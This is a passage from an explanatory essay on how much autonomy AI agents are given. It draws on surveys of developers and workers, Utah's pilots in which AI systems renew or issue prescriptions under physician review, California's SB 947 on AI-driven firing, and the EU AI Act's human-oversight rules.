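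The respondents' main difficulty was getting agents to work dependably. Of the 29 who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Another 17% chose compliance and users' trust, and one person (3%) chose transparency and governance. In the interviews, most teams had no quick way to tell whether an agent's work was right. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of test tasks with known answers. Pan and colleagues call coding a rare case in which software can check the work.

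These answers fit two of the earlier explanations for low autonomy, that agents can't yet complete the work and that buyers can't tell whether it is good. They give less support to the idea that the law is the main obstacle. But engineers supplied the answers, and a company's lawyers might have ranked the problems differently. A survey of deployed systems also leaves out any project that lawyers stopped.

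### Who answered, and when

Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and events for agent builders, and advertised the survey partly through events and a course at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Firms whose agents had failed, or whose policies forbade interviews, are probably missing. The samples are also small. Even if the 60 people who answered the question about steps had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

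The data are also old for this field, because developers have since released several generations of stronger models. If firms kept agents under close control because the agents were unreliable, they should have loosened that control by now. Surveys from 2026 provide only indirect evidence on this, because their questions were different.

The largest survey is by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,719 people who responded between 4 May and 8 June. Among respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Agents were still uncommon in any one department. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the highest figure was 12%, for IT, followed by knowledge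 management at 11% and software engineering at 10%.

Of the 1,490 respondents who described their own use of AI at work, 72% were senior managers or executives, who may not know how often their staff overrule an agent. Reports of "scaling" are also weak evidence of autonomy, because a company can give thousands of employees an agent that only writes drafts. Executives' expectations are a poor guide to outcomes as well. In 2025, 32% of respondents at companies using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had.

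Other evidence suggests that people still check most of what agents do. A survey by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises, and that about half of agent projects are still trials or pilots. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites both figures. The 69% is a share of decisions, so its similarity to Pan and colleagues' 68%, which is a share of systems, is a coincidence.

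In software, at least, people may be moving their checks to the end of the agent's work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of the software practitioners surveyed said they check the result after the agent finishes, while 30.8% said they review changes step by step. A quarter said they paid limited or reduced attention to the agent's permission requests. So an agent can work more autonomously while a person still makes the final decision, though that person may be paying less attention.

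*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes agents at the bank DBS that draft assessments of corporate borrowers for about 1,500 employees. The payments company Stripe reports that it merges more than 1,300 code changes made by agents each week, after people have reviewed them. Both firms use agents to produce the work, although only code has a fast outcome signal, and Stripe has people review the code despite that signal.

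It is less clear whether such reviews are worthwhile. According to the website Manthan, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) found in *The Enterprise AI Playbook* that productivity gains were larger where people reviewed only the exceptions than where they approved every output. That would support Branwen, but The People Space's *What 51 real AI deployments reveal about where value actually comes from* reports that all 51 deployments in the study had already passed the pilot stage and produced measurable value. A study of successes can't show how often lightly supervised deployments fail, and firms may have chosen light supervision for easier work.

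### What workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs. The main question was how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

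On average, workers favoured automation (a score above 3) for 46.1% of the tasks. Their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work, and many also said the tasks were repetitive. In arts, design and media, among the fuzzier fields, workers favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks. Some workers in these fields would accept help with managing projects but not with creating the content.

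The same difference can exist within one job. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, surveyed 202 workers about how pointless 171 tasks felt. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs. Tasks that felt meaningful often involved decisions and judgement, while pointless ones tended to be routine. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought that more pointless tasks needed less human involvement.

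So workers are generally keener to give up routine tasks than those that require judgement. But a task that feels pointless can still be hard to check. Processing loan applications and preparing and reviewing legal documents were among the tasks that felt most pointless, yet a flaw in a contract may stay hidden for years. Neither study included a question about how soon workers learn whether they did a task well, so the results can't show whether a lack of outcome signals makes people reluctant to delegate.

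They do show that some reluctance has nothing to do with an AI system's ability. The main question in the Stanford survey assumed that the system could do the task, yet workers gave lower scores to tasks they enjoyed and to those where they feared for their jobs, though both relationships were fairly weak. When a separate spoken question asked how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed worries or other negative feelings, and 45% of that group doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable. Better training of AI systems might persuade those who doubt AI's ability, but it wouldn't persuade workers who are reluctant because they enjoy the task.

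Workers also wanted to stay more involved than AI experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership with the AI system. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Anthropic's chatbot around the start of 2025. This fits the view that early usage records reflect who adopted AI first more than who wanted to delegate.

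A more recent survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. Between April and July 2026, it questioned 289 American adults who had experience with AI. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel arrangements than professional tasks or health matters. Those willing to let AI do at least a little of a task also described how it should do so. In 66.2% of usable answers they asked for help or collaboration, and in 48% they asked the system to do the task or produce the finished result (one answer could count as both).

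Wheeler and colleagues interpret the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the system does much of the work and people stay involved or keep the final say. However, people explicitly kept a right to review, choose or overrule in only 8.8% of the answers. Some may have taken that right for granted, but the answers are weak evidence that people would insist on it.

Workers' wishes also have limited influence on what their employers buy. The manufacturer's clerk may be glad to hand over the customer records to an agent, and its sales manager may want to keep negotiating with distributors, but the directors will decide both. They may keep the sales manager because they don't trust the agent's judgement, or replace her because the agent is cheaper.

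## Cases where the law decides whether an AI system may act

The pump manufacturer's directors can choose how much negotiating to leave to an agent. A clinic has less choice, because the law normally lets only licensed people prescribe drugs. If a system could start acting as soon as the law allowed it, with no new training, its earlier role as an adviser would show little about how its developer had trained it. Utah has changed its rules to let several medical systems act, while California's legislature has voted to restrict automated firing.

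### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that answers patients' questions and offers them a $39 video visit with a physician. On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, state officials would not enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against Doctronic for 12 months, with one possible extension, if it followed the agreed procedure.

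Suppose a patient in Utah is running out of blood pressure tablets. She proves her identity and photographs the bottle. The system checks the label against prescription records in the Surescripts network and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, started other medicines or developed new health problems. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the agreement lets the system authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

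The agreement lists 192 drugs, including vitamin E and blood thinners. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and tightening the rules for several others. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for example, the system would have to ask about bleeding and refer any worrying answer to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. These limits depend on how dangerous each drug is and which test results the system may lack, not on how Doctronic trained its AI.

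Physicians' supervision is supposed to decrease as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Under this schedule, the same system could advise a physician about patient 250 and make the decision itself for patient 251, but the change isn't automatic. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It said Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before that changed. In October, physicians still had to approve every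 renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

Formally, the system has so far been only an adviser. But Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that although doctors were still involved, "the AI is still doing all the work".

### What the physicians' agreement measures

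The state has published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who thought the referral too cautious 31% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, these percentages would give:

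| System's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Too cautious | 87 |

The 65 recommendations that physicians wanted to investigate further matter most for the later stages, when the system would send such prescriptions straight to the pharmacy. If physicians then reviewed a 10% sample of renewals, they would probably see six or seven of the 65, and only after the patients had received their drugs. Many of these renewals might have been safe, since a missing laboratory result can turn out to be normal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk in cases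 of disagreement no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's physicians supplied the data, though the state has started an independent review. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether the system can replace a reviewer, but it isn't an outcome signal, because it doesn't measure whether patients stay healthier.

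The state had planned to collect most of its data on benefits in later stages, once it had better evidence of safety. It may therefore let the system act alone based on experts' approval, before anyone knows much about the results. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of outcome signals keeps AI systems advisers.

Permission to act could help supply the missing outcome signals. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic promised to feed clinical outcomes back into the system's training. If it does, the system will have learned from outcomes because officials first allowed it to act, whereas the training view assumes that the learning comes first.

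### Where the same software may only advise

US federal law gives developers a reason to sell AI systems that advise rather than act. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it. One condition is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A program that suggests a prescription renewal to a physician and explains its reasons might qualify. If the program authorised the renewal itself, no professional would review the decision, and it would be much harder to show that the exemption applied.

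Utah can waive only its own rules, and its agreement with Doctronic leaves federal law in force. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports a former FDA chief counsel's view that the agency might defer to the states or eventually require authorisation. If the FDA did require authorisation, Doctronic could lose its freedom to act without any change in its software.

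Doctronic has physicians in all 50 states, but the waiver that lets its AI renew prescriptions covers only residents of Utah. Elsewhere, the AI can discuss a patient's blood pressure tablets with her, but a licensed person has to renew the prescription. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes how some states restrict what medical chatbots may do, while others allow AI-supported prescribing under supervision.

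Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In one of them, Nolla Health's system chooses a first treatment for acne, whereas Doctronic's can only continue a treatment that a clinician chose. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400. After that, a physician will check at least 10% each month.

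Nolla's chief executive defended this freedom by pointing out that acne creams carry little risk. Patients can also see within months whether their skin has improved. Because acne treatment is both fairly safe and fairly easy to check, we can't tell from this pilot whether safety or ease of checking matters more to regulators. Doctronic's blood thinners are better evidence. The state responded to their risks with extra conditions on the system's use, even though it had no better outcome data for the safer drugs on the list.

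### Firing workers in California

Firing is fuzzier than renewing a prescription, because an employer never learns how a dismissed worker would have performed. In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 947, a bill that bars employers from relying solely on AI systems to fire or discipline workers (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*).

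According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, an employer that relies *primarily* on a system's output must have a human reviewer conduct an independent investigation and compile corroborating or supporting information. The same rule applies to "deactivation", which usually means cutting off a worker's access to a platform such as a delivery app. The legislature could still amend the bill after that analysis, but *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, also describes a duty to review and corroborate the decision.

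Suppose an AI system at the manufacturer's warehouse recommends dismissing a worker who packs too few pumps. A manager who reads the system's score and clicks "approve" has not investigated anything. To comply, she would presumably have to look at the packing records herself and check whether, for instance, a machine was broken that month. If this takes her a day, the system has saved the company little time on the decision.

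Most workers have missed a target at some point, so a reviewer looking for corroboration can probably find some for almost any dismissal. This weakens the duty, but the bill partly makes up for it by giving workers the right to know whether AI was involved and to request the data behind the decision. An employer has more reason to investigate properly if the worker may later challenge the result.

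In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that his objections included notification requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". SB 947's review duty covers firing and discipline but not hiring, although hiring decisions are also hard to check. Lawmakers evidently didn't choose which decisions to cover by whether anyone can check the outcome.

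### Supervision without approval in Europe

The European Union's AI Act treats most systems that help to hire, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Employers that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

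Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A firm could let a system work through hundreds of applications while a trained employee watches for problems, much as experienced users supervise coding agents. European lawmakers have also postponed the duty, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and firing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

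### Review in name only

Article 14 warns about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If reviewers usually accept whatever the system recommends, a legal duty to keep a person involved may change little.

The Utah figures don't show whether this is happening. Physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations, which could mean that the system is good at the job or that they read quickly and trusted it. They weren't approving everything, since they asked for more information in the other 9% of cases and judged many referrals too cautious. A better test would be to slip known mistakes into the physicians' queue. If they caught 18 out of 20, the review would clearly be worthwhile, but if they caught only three, their agreement would be little evidence of the system's quality.

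Human review can also be superficial without AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewal requests and pays limited attention to each patient's recent results, though it concedes that precise national data are lacking. The American College of Physicians objects that a renewal request can be an important chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and wants a physician to review each one at the time. Both could be right, since a physician who skims the queue may also miss that chance.

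In some cases the law lets a person be involved in name only. Utah's agreement protects clinicians who rely on Doctronic's system "solely by being the named prescriber" and never interact with the patient. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name although no person writes them. Anyone who counted names on prescriptions would wrongly conclude that people were still making these decisions. Usage records that show a person was involved in most of an agent's actions may mislead in a similar way.

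Liability gives companies a stronger reason to ensure that review is more than a formality, as it does in Catalini and colleagues' model. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Even so, TechTarget reports that Stanford researcher Michelle Mello thinks the contract leaves unclear how far Doctronic is accountable if an error injures a patient.

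### How much permission explains

These cases count against the last step of the training argument. Doctronic's AI is allowed to renew prescriptions in Utah but only to discuss them in other states, and a change in the law could immediately narrow or widen its role. Training still matters, because Utah presumably would not have approved a system that physicians constantly overruled. But the law may limit a system to advising even if it is good enough to act, and officials may let a system act before its effects on patients are known.

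It is hard to tell from these few cases how many AI systems are advisers mainly because of the law, since the cases come from fields where lawmakers already pay close attention to who makes decisions. Nobody needs a licence to choose a market for irrigation pumps or a direction for research, so the law is less likely to explain why AI systems only advise on those choices. Engineers who build agents also rarely rank governance as their main difficulty, and many teams limit their agents voluntarily.

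Estimating the law's effect would require comparing the same system in places that allow it to act and places that don't. If Doctronic gets permission in other states (it has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri), researchers could count how many renewals it completes alone before and after each state allows it. They would also need to know how often clinics kept a physician's review after the law stopped requiring it. If most clinics kept it, the law would explain less of the system's advisory role than the Utah pilot suggests.
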